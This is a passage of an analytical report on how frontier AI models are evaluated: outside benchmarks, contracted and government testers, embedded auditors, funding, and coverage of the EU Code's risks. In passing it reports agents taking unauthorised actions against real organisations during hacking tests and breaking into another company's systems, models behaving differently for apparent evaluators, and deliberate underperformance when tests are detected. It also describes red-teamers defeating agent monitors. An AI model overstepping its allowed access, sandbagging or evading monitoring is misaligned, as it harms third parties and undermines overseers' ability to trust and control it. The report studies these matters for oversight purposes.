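Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk, so Opus 4 fell well short. Epoch AI found the threshold puzzling because five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the maximum score was 100%, and Anthropic didn't publish the scoring rubric. Anthropic also acknowledged that it wasn't sure how its measurements translated into real-world help. Its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, and it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills.

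Anthropic explained the decision by referring to continued improvement in models' knowledge of these weapons, which is close to what the outside benchmarks measure, but it didn't single out any of them. The virology test probably made it harder to rule out the danger, since Opus 4 had beaten the human experts on it. Without that test, Anthropic would still have had the trial and the red-teaming, and it would probably have made the same decision. Removing all the outside tests would have left it with less evidence, but under its own standard, missing evidence is not a reason to relax safeguards.

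xAI's 2025 rule worked differently. Removing the virology test from its card would have had no effect on whether Grok 4 met the conditions for release, although the company might have had less reason to add filters. Removing MASK would have eliminated one of the two conditions altogether. MASK therefore had a stronger formal position at xAI than any outside test had at Anthropic, but the virology test probably had more practical effect, because Anthropic acted on the uncertainty that its biology results left and xAI released a model that had failed MASK.

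## Contracted and government testing before release

A developer that runs someone else's benchmark decides which version of the model to test, when to test it and what to conclude. SpaceXAI could therefore report a virology score about three times the experts' average and still rate its model below its own thresholds. Outsiders have a larger role in pre-release testing, because they run the tests themselves and often publish their own account of the results. But they need the developer's permission, and the developer can set conditions.

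### What outside testers get

Someone who runs a benchmark on a released model usually has to test it with its filters and trained refusals in place. A developer can turn the filters off for a contracted or government tester, or supply a helpful-only model. The tester's specialists can then question the model at length, ideally while the developer still has time to change it.

Outside evaluators still have narrow access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that most have worked through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model. They can see how the model answers, but not how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally or what it allows those agents to do.

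Testing with fewer safeguards is also riskier. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026 in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%). The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

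### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio tests unreleased models with the same benchmarks that it supplies to developers. From April 2 to April 9, 2026, it had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off. It ran its benchmarks, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total talking to the models. All three had PhDs, and together they had 36 years of laboratory experience.

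The scores higher than those of nearly all the experts came from the benchmarks. SecureBio could have run the same questions after release, but the answers would probably have been less complete. GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the human pathogen questions, while GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. Filters probably account for some of the gap, though the two models may also behave differently.

GPT-5.5, tested with its filters off, declined fewer of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, than GPT-5.4 did with its filters on. SecureBio therefore couldn't tell how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests in public use. A tester who wants to know both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work needs access to more than one version.

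SecureBio learned things from the conversations that it couldn't learn from its benchmarks. One scientist described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. It also correctly interpreted two figures from that study. Scientists in conversation can draw on their own unpublished results, while a benchmark can include such results, as OpenAI's later Bio-Probe does, only after someone collects them and writes the questions.

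The model also misread a published paper and defended its false conclusion until the scientist pointed out the error. A question set with one answer per question would have recorded the mistake, but not that the model defended it. That defense matters for judging uplift because a beginner might never notice the error.

On dangerous topics, the model usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this would reduce the model's usefulness more for novices than for experienced scientists, who might still get help choosing a research direction. SecureBio also found that some replies began as refusals but went on to include useful information, so simply counting refusals would overstate how much the model withheld.

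In about seven hours each, scientists can find surprising behavior but can't establish how common it is. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether determined users could get around the safeguards. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical biosecurity concern. This conclusion relies heavily on conversations that outsiders can't repeat.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without refusals

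OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026. SecureBio had already tested several versions, including one that OpenAI described as representative of the model it would launch, and a helpful-only version of the same model.

The launch candidate scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks than any model SecureBio had previously tested. It scored about 54% on the virology test, 60% on the molecular biology test and 68% on World Class Bio. In ReproBAIT, a model has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The launch candidate recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

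SecureBio put the World Class Bio score about nine points above GPT-5.5's, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored around 59%. The early version had scored 53.2% in April. Either the released model was better or SecureBio tested it differently, so the pre-release score was an imperfect guide to how the released model would perform.

SecureBio got its most striking result from the helpful-only version, which set a record on the task related to the safety screening of DNA orders. The launch candidate refused that task outright, so testing it alone would have shown that the model was unwilling to do the task, but not whether it could. The record is less alarming because SecureBio's specialists said the model's approach was already known, and they thought it would be inconvenient for someone planning harm.

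After the limited release, SecureBio ran BioTIER with the safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Anyone with the prompts and ordinary access to the model could have gotten these results.

| Model | Finding | What SecureBio needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% on the virology test | Its standard benchmark |
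| GPT-5.5 | Almost no refusals on the human pathogen test | Its standard benchmark, probably with filters off |
| GPT-5.5 | Proposed experiments close to an unpublished study | Conversation with an expert |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% on World Class Bio | Its standard benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Record on the DNA-screening task | A helpful-only version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% of high-risk prompts refused | The released model, with safeguards on |

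Most of the numbers came from standard benchmarks, and private access mainly made them available sooner. Fewer findings required private access, but those were more useful for deciding which safeguards the model needed. SecureBio's later work on GPT-6.2 Astra supports this, since OpenAI supplied a version with stronger refusals after learning of SecureBio's findings. No virology score alone is known to have led to a comparable change.

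### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on three private suites of hacking tasks. FrontierCyber's goals involve real software and hardware with no weaknesses planted in advance. CyScenarioBench covers longer, multi-stage operations, and the Atomic Challenges test narrower skills. Irregular compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

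| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
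| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on the two harder suites and had little room to improve on most of the third. Reporting just the network and vulnerability scores would have made the new model look only slightly better than the old one. The FrontierCyber results give a very different impression, so OpenAI's choice of an outside tester with a harder suite affected what anyone could learn about the model.

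The difficulty labels are less convincing. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The predictions were therefore partly wrong for these models, and outsiders can't examine the challenges to find out why. Cybench's times from human competitions are also flawed, but they at least record how long somebody took.

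### The UK institute's December results

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published scores from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest test of this kind. The institute designed the network in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and didn't deliberately leave a way in.

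GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of a high success rate, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still achieve them about 5% of the time.

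Two outside bodies using separate tests thus found a large improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The jump looks much bigger on Zero Energy, partly because a run counts only if the model completes the whole attack. A moderate improvement on individual steps can therefore greatly raise the completion rate. If an attack has ten independent steps, a model that completes each step 70% of the time will finish about 3% of attacks (0.7¹⁰), while one that completes each step 99% of the time will finish about 90%.

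The institute tested all three models with their hacking safeguards disabled, and it cautions that the results don't reflect performance in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might have noticed the attack. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test that both newer models passed, so the improvement is hard to dismiss.

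OpenAI had already released both Astra models when the institute published these scores. The company may have seen the scores earlier, but the public couldn't use them to judge whether the release was sensible. Zero Energy may already be too easy to measure further progress, since two models passed every completed run in its first published results. The institute would then have to make it harder or score something else, such as time or cost.

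### Who chooses the domain

By choosing a tester, a developer largely chooses which domain gets tested. SecureBio specializes in biology and Irregular in hacking, so neither is likely to tell OpenAI that it has overlooked a risk such as harmful manipulation. Both have considerable freedom within their fields. SecureBio kept control of its method for GPT-5.6 Sol and included a test of rebuilding biological AI tools, which OpenAI might not have thought to run.

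Uma Kalkar and three co-authors argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers also largely control who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted. They cite reports of developers demanding very short turnaround times. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which was long enough for benchmarks and conversations but far too short for a laboratory trial.

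Developers' policies let them decide when they need outside evaluation. Anthropic promises it "as appropriate", as Charnock and colleagues note, and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves the decision to developers. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" to confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise, which are reasonable purposes.

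A government is more independent in choosing what to test. The UK institute built Zero Energy with another government agency, not with OpenAI, but it has published results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other developers' models later. Until it does, readers can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or merely the first to be tested.

The builder of an open benchmark has less control over each test than a private tester does, but its influence is harder for a developer to take away. Anyone can run WMDP on a released model, whether or not the developer likes the result. If OpenAI stopped inviting SecureBio, SecureBio could still test the public versions, but it would lose access to helpful-only models and to versions still in development.

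### Testers inside the company

Charnock and colleagues favor embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

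These projects come closer than benchmark work to letting outsiders discover a problem that isn't on the developer's list, because a tester who can read incident reports and interview staff may find one. But both projects were small, and each began with a subject that the company had agreed to let them examine.

In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", because evaluators who share an office with the staff may become reluctant to criticize them. Mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, shares that worry but also says that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Both points are plausible, but they conflict, because the contact with staff that auditors need could also make them less critical.

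Even with access to a model, testers may not see how it normally behaves. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that leading models answered differently depending on who appeared to be asking. The average effect was small, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to be AI company employees. An outside expert who sounds like a professional tester might also get more cautious answers.

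### Who pays

Neither SecureBio nor Irregular said in its posts about these models whether OpenAI had paid for the work. SecureBio thanked OpenAI and said it looked forward to further work with developers, and Irregular praised the company's commitment to testing. Such courtesies are normal, but they show that the testers hope to be useful to the companies they assess. SecureBio published an unflattering 66% result, which is some evidence that this hope hasn't stopped it from reporting unfavorable findings.

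Philanthropy pays for some of the benchmark builders' work. In March 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for SecureBio to measure how virologists working as a group perform on its test. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* also lists $18,550 for a public dashboard of biology scores and $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general work.

The smallest sums can affect how people interpret a benchmark. Virologists would probably score higher than their solo average of 22.1% if they discussed their answers, especially if disagreement among them was one reason for that low figure. The same model score would look less impressive against that group baseline. The dashboard shows scores even when a developer leaves them out of a system card. The $4 million can keep SecureBio going if a developer stops buying its services.

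Donor funding doesn't guarantee neutrality, especially when a small set of funders supports much of the field. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as too unpredictable for a large system of outside testing and proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This would make testers less dependent on any one company, but the Forum represents the companies being assessed, so someone else would need to choose the testers.

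The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. This is close to accurate for privately contracted testing, but "entirely" is too strong given the UK institute's work and the many groups that test released models without permission.

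### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Testers have tried to agree on shared terms that developers could not easily bargain away. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published its first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The standard covers access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside. SecureBio aimed to follow the Forum's guidelines when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

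In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter about evaluators working inside developers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

- Independence, including full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings.
- Several evaluation organisations covering different risks, with freedom to report disagreements.
- Openness about methods, findings and terms, with only limited, temporary redactions.
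- Protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering result.
- Access equal to that of a developer's highly privileged employees.

The ban on contingent payment still allows a developer to pay an ordinary fee, but the letter also says evaluators shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. SecureBio licenses its benchmarks to several AI companies. Whether that would disqualify it from an embedded role depends on what counts as "significant", which the letter doesn't define.

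Redaction is the most likely source of conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised embedded evaluators the right to publish, but the company could still remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. It couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The Forum's position is fairly close. It also accepts redactions for security and intellectual property, but it wants a time limit and makes no exception for legal privilege. A company might stretch that exception to cover embarrassing internal discussions.

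Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum is itself too close to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the Forum members' shared donors and the movement of staff between evaluators and developers. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that AEF-1 misses recent employment at a developer, pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

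His most serious objection is that no such standard can remove an evaluator's interest in future access. An evaluator may soften a report to get another invitation, even if its contract guarantees editorial control and a fixed fee. This is a weakness of testing that requires the developer's consent, but it doesn't show that any particular report is biased. Some of the overlap among staff is also hard to avoid when few people have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would address job offers but not repeat invitations.

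### What Illinois requires

A legal duty to use third parties could make invitations less important. Illinois adopted such a duty in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which applies to large developers of frontier models. Charnock and colleagues quote two of its provisions. A developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. It must also hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with that section of the law. Kalkar and her co-authors say the audits start in 2028.

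An auditor might check that a company followed its published framework without testing what its model knows about virology. Neither provision requires an outsider to test each new model before release or names a benchmark. The developer also hires its own auditor, so it keeps much of the choice that worries critics of the present system.

The law could still increase outsiders' influence over time. Once a company has described how it uses third parties, an annual auditor can check whether it did what it described. But companies have a reason to keep the wording vague, because a promise to seek outside testing "as appropriate" would give the auditor little to check. California's Senate Bill 813 instead creates an official designation that expert organisations must obtain by 2028 if they want to act as independent verifiers, but it doesn't require developers to use them.

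### A simulation of public and withheld benchmarks

One argument for keeping test questions private is that developers can't tailor a model to questions they haven't seen, so scores should be closer to what users experience. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using a simulated market.

The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes scores, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 monthly rounds. Each developer has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, and chooses how to divide its budget. The decisions for the developers, funders and regulator are made by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

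On each of the 13 benchmarks, a model's score is a weighted sum of its abilities, plus some random error. Customers also care about some abilities more than others, and their satisfaction depends on the model's true abilities. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose priorities are closest to the benchmark's weights.

They then compared a market in which every benchmark was public with one in which every benchmark was withheld. In the simulation, withholding a benchmark changes its weights somewhat, because a hidden set of questions may reward a slightly different mix of abilities from the public set. If **c** is the list of a model's abilities and **w** the list of weights, the score changes by

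**c** · (**w**<sub>withheld</sub> − **w**<sub>public</sub>)

A model can score higher or lower on a public test than on its withheld version if the two weight subjects differently. In an invented example, a model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge. Each public test gives its main subject a weight of 0.65 and the other 0.35, while the withheld versions weight both equally. The model therefore scores 69.5 on the public reasoning test and 60.5 on the public knowledge test, but 65 on both withheld versions.

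| Invented test | Public score | Withheld score | User satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reasoning | 69.5 | 65 | 60 | Narrows from 9.5 to 5 |
| Mostly knowledge | 60.5 | 65 | 58 | Widens from 2.5 to 7 |

The model is equally capable in every case. Withholding the knowledge test gives more weight to reasoning, where the model is stronger, so its score rises but user satisfaction doesn't change.

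When language models made the decisions, withholding the benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of 13. It widened the gap on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, and did so in all ten repetitions. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine. As a check, Dave and colleagues withheld the benchmarks without changing the weights. Each gap then widened in 40–70% of repetitions, with no stable pattern, so the change in weights, rather than secrecy alone, explains the main result.

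The findings depend heavily on choices the researchers made. They set the benchmarks' weights, estimated what customers need, and assumed that hidden questions would reward different abilities. When they counted only customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction. Adding a test of specialist knowledge at the start stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening in the fixed-rule runs. Dave and colleagues therefore treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast of any real market.

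The simulation is even less like the testing of dangerous abilities. It leaves out the private capability tests that developers use under their safety frameworks, and customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for risk. A biology test could match what users want and still provide little evidence of whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help.

A builder willing to compare models' scores on its public and withheld questions could still test the hypothesis on a real benchmark. The WMDP team did this on a small scale and found similar scores on both sets, so withholding questions doesn't seem to have changed what that test rewarded. SecureBio could do something similar by publishing a small, harmless sample of its virology questions and reporting models' scores on both the sample and the rest.

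## Public tests compared with official lists of risks

Developers have usually chosen the risk domain before they invite an outside tester. The European Union has written its own list of risks for developers to assess, so researchers can check how well public tests cover the risks that a public authority has chosen.

### The four risks in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to highly capable models, but it says little about how. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code, which was published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.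 Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including making such weapons easier to build.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
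- Hacking, specifically large-scale, sophisticated attacks.
- Harmful manipulation of people's behaviour.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. The Code mentions privacy, discrimination and the environment here only as examples to consider. Early drafts had named infringement of fundamental rights alongside the main risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

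For each of the four named risks, the Code requires a company to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For any other risk, the company can use different criteria if tiers don't suit. The Code therefore creates much stronger demand for capability tests for the four named risks than for other risks.

Developers still choose the tests. The Code lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of acceptable methods, and CSET points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Benchmark builders have one way to influence the choice of tests, because the Code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research. If a nonprofit published a clearly better test, a signatory might have to explain why it was still using an older one. The amount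 of pressure this creates will depend on the EU's AI Office, which receives the companies' reports.

Those reports must be more detailed than the public ones, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for release would fail. The three public biology reports from spring 2025 included neither. But companies have to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET criticizes this limit. Because of it, a count of tests in public system cards could also miss some of the evidence that regulators see.

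The Code could also make outside testers less dependent on invitations. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But the companies set the selection criteria, and models that count as similarly safe to an existing one are exempt.

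### A count of 194,955 benchmark questions

One group of researchers tried to measure how well common benchmarks match the Code. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities (tendencies, such as inventing facts) that each question tests.

The labels came from the Code's list of possible sources of risk. The final Code has 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, but the researchers used 13 and 9, with no label for capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights or for misalignment with human values.

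They found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. Only 17 questions tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 tested hacking. In the latest version of the paper, the average benchmark devotes 61.6% of its relevant questions to hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), 31.2% to unreliable performance and 17.2% to bias. These shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

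The shares differ between versions of the paper and depend on the method of averaging. Pooling all the questions, so that large benchmarks count for more, gives 53.7% for hallucination and 28.9% for bias. The paper finds no questions on the three loss-of-control abilities, whichever method is used.

### What the count left out

The zeros are believable, since exam questions rarely require a model to take actions, but they come from only six tests. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, supplied 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 30%. The rest came from BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. MMLU is usually described as having about 16,000 questions, so the 115,700 counted here probably include practice questions distributed with it.

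None of the six benchmarks tests agents or was designed to measure a dangerous ability, and Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers chose the benchmarks they considered most common in developers' public documents and acknowledged that the selection wasn't exhaustive. They left out WMDP, the virology test, Cybench and RE-Bench, each of which had appeared in a developer's report by June 2025. RE-Bench consists of AI research tasks, so including it would have removed one of the three zeros.

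The share of questions about a risk is also a poor measure of how well that risk is covered. Adding WMDP's biology and chemistry questions (1,681 by Epoch AI's count) would raise the number of weapons questions from 17 to 1,698, still only about 0.9% of the enlarged set. Cybench would add only 40 tasks, but some took the fastest human team many hours.

The labels are less reliable than the main check suggests. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the language model's labels agreed well with theirs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But weapons questions were so rare that a sample of that size would contain about 0.05 of them on average, so the check provides almost no evidence on whether the model can recognise them.

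The model seems to have applied at least one label wrongly to many questions. It classed 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities in harmful ways. About 41% of the exam is mathematics, so hundreds of mathematics questions must have received that label. The 1,852 questions make up more than half of those the researchers counted towards weapons risk.

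They reported that 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, mainly because they treated hallucination and bias as components of it. But getting a history question wrong doesn't show that a model can manipulate people. They also added up the totals for each label, so questions with two labels were counted twice. Only 642 questions (0.3%) were about manipulating, persuading or deceiving anyone.

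The study is good evidence that widely used general benchmarks test few of the abilities on the EU's list, but it doesn't show that public tests of those abilities are missing.

### The Joint Research Centre's two triggers

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines tests designed for safety. It is based on the third draft of the Code. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published it as an external study, so it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

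The table compares Vanschoren's assessment with the number of questions on the ability closest to each risk (third column). The last column gives examples of tests outside the six.

| Risk | Share of questions, as reported | Questions on the central ability | Vanschoren's view of current tests | Examples outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 1.7% | 17 | Several efforts under way | WMDP, virology test |
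| Hacking | 0.8% | 31 | Quite mature | Cybench, CyberGym |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 (evading oversight) | Early stages | RE-Bench |
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 | Early stages | MakeMePay, OpenDeception |

The two sources disagree most about manipulation, and Vanschoren's view is more convincing. His examples include OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one model tries to persuade another to transfer money, and OpenDeception, which simulates situations such as telephone fraud. Both resemble manipulation much more closely than a general knowledge quiz does, but the money and the victims aren't real.

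For loss of control, his main example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. As of 2025, it had been doubling about every seven months. An agent that can work alone for longer could do more damage if it escaped control, but the time horizon doesn't measure whether the agent would resist being shut down.

Vanschoren's main proposal is about which models should face the Act's strictest duties. CSET explains that the EU currently presumes a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Vanschoren would have regulators combine two triggers: high general capability and harmful propensities shown on safety benchmarks. The second is meant to catch a model that isn't among the most capable but is unusually easy to misuse.

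To limit the cost, he suggests testing in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take a cheap set of capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded the capability threshold or were intended for sensitive uses, such as medicine, would then take detailed tests for weapons, hacking and other named risks.

The tiers undermine part of the proposal. A fairly weak model with unusual knowledge of weapons could fall below the first threshold and never undergo the weapons test. The second trigger is meant partly to catch such models. The first tier also relies on quick tests for the two risks whose tests Vanschoren considers least developed. Adding a hazardous-knowledge test such as WMDP to the first tier would help identify models with unusual weapons knowledge and require little extra work.

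Vanschoren also wants regulators to help define safety benchmarks, and suggests that expert groups update them about every six months. Developers now choose among public tests, but an official list would let a public body decide which builders' tests count.

### Social impacts that outsiders test and developers leave out

Large developers were already worried about weapons and hacking. Bias, privacy and environmental harm are a better test of whether outsiders can get a neglected subject into developers' reports, because outsiders have studied these subjects for years.

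Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations.

That gap exaggerates the difference in effort. The team found the outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias would naturally be detailed about bias, while a developer's report scored zero for every subject it omitted. The scores also measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound. The low scores for individual companies are still informative. The table gives averages for reports published at release.

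| Developer | Bias | Privacy | Environment | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Reporting has also declined. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Quarterly averages depend on which companies released models that quarter, but Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies too. Meta reported bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

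Bias is the clearest case of a subject with plenty of free tests. BBQ alone has more than 58,000 questions and has been available for years, yet developers began reporting less about bias. Publishing a test evidently isn't enough to get developers to report results. Similarly, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had free access to WMDP for a year without publishing biology results.

The evidence is weaker for some of the other subjects, because no public test could cover them. Only developers know how much energy they used in training or how they treated the people who labelled their data. Just 8% of the developers' reports covered that labour, and outsiders had published very little about it.

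### What developers said about the gaps

To find out why reporting was thin, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit developers in September 2025. One said companies mostly run these evaluations when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or when regulation requires them. The same person said bias got reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and was something to play down in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

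Interviewees also explained why developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. It is easier to define than bias, and a model that produces it can embarrass the company immediately. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* similarly lists misaligned incentives as an obstacle and recommends that policymakers explore where rules are needed.

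Incentives are only part of the explanation. One interviewee said there were no evaluations for bias because it depended so much on context, even though tens of thousands of test questions were available. They may have meant that the existing tests weren't good enough to rely on. If developers widely share this view, a better bias test might still change what they report. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common the view is, and few interviewees came from outside Europe and North America.

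The Code may widen the gap in attention between risk domains. If companies report what regulation requires, the four risks it names should get more attention, while reporting on bias and environmental impact remains largely optional. xAI's 2026 framework fits this prediction, since xAI attributed its new list of domains, which includes manipulation, to the Code.

Researchers influenced the official list by helping to write it. The Code's safety chapter names academics and other outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of its working groups. One of them is Anka Reuel, a lead author of the social-impacts study. But the four named risks in the final list don't include bias or privacy, so helping to draft the Code didn't guarantee that a researcher's subject would be included.

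### Why loss of control and manipulation are hard to test

A public benchmark usually tests a model by itself, but loss of control also depends on the people and software supervising the model. The same model could be safe at a company that monitors every action and dangerous at one that gives it broad access and rarely checks what it does. METR, working privately inside Anthropic, could examine the monitoring directly, which isn't possible with a downloadable set of tasks.

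Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Code's definition of deception includes deliberately underperforming when a model detects an evaluation. Publishing test scenarios makes them easier to recognise, because later models may be trained on them. A builder can keep the scenarios private, but then outsiders can't check whether they are realistic.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out statistically. If a model behaves well in all *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. A perfect record in 1,000 trials can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate a model doing a million similar tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. Tests of ability are less affected, because one successful attack shows that a model can carry it out.

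The best evidence about manipulation would come from real people, but researchers can't ethically push volunteers into serious harm. Simulated people avoid this problem, but they may be easier or harder to influence than real ones. Anthropic gave its use of simulated people as one reason for calling its manipulation result inconclusive.

Even harmless experiments can be expensive. If a model's arguments raised the share of people making a certain choice from 50% to 52%, an experiment would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An effect that small could still matter if the model talked to millions of people.

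Benchmark builders also have to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation. A model that persuades someone to see a doctor may use similar techniques to one that persuades someone to send money to a fraudster, and a test that scores only the change in behaviour would treat them alike. The European Commission (2025), summarising a review of research on benchmarks, warns that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they are trying to measure.

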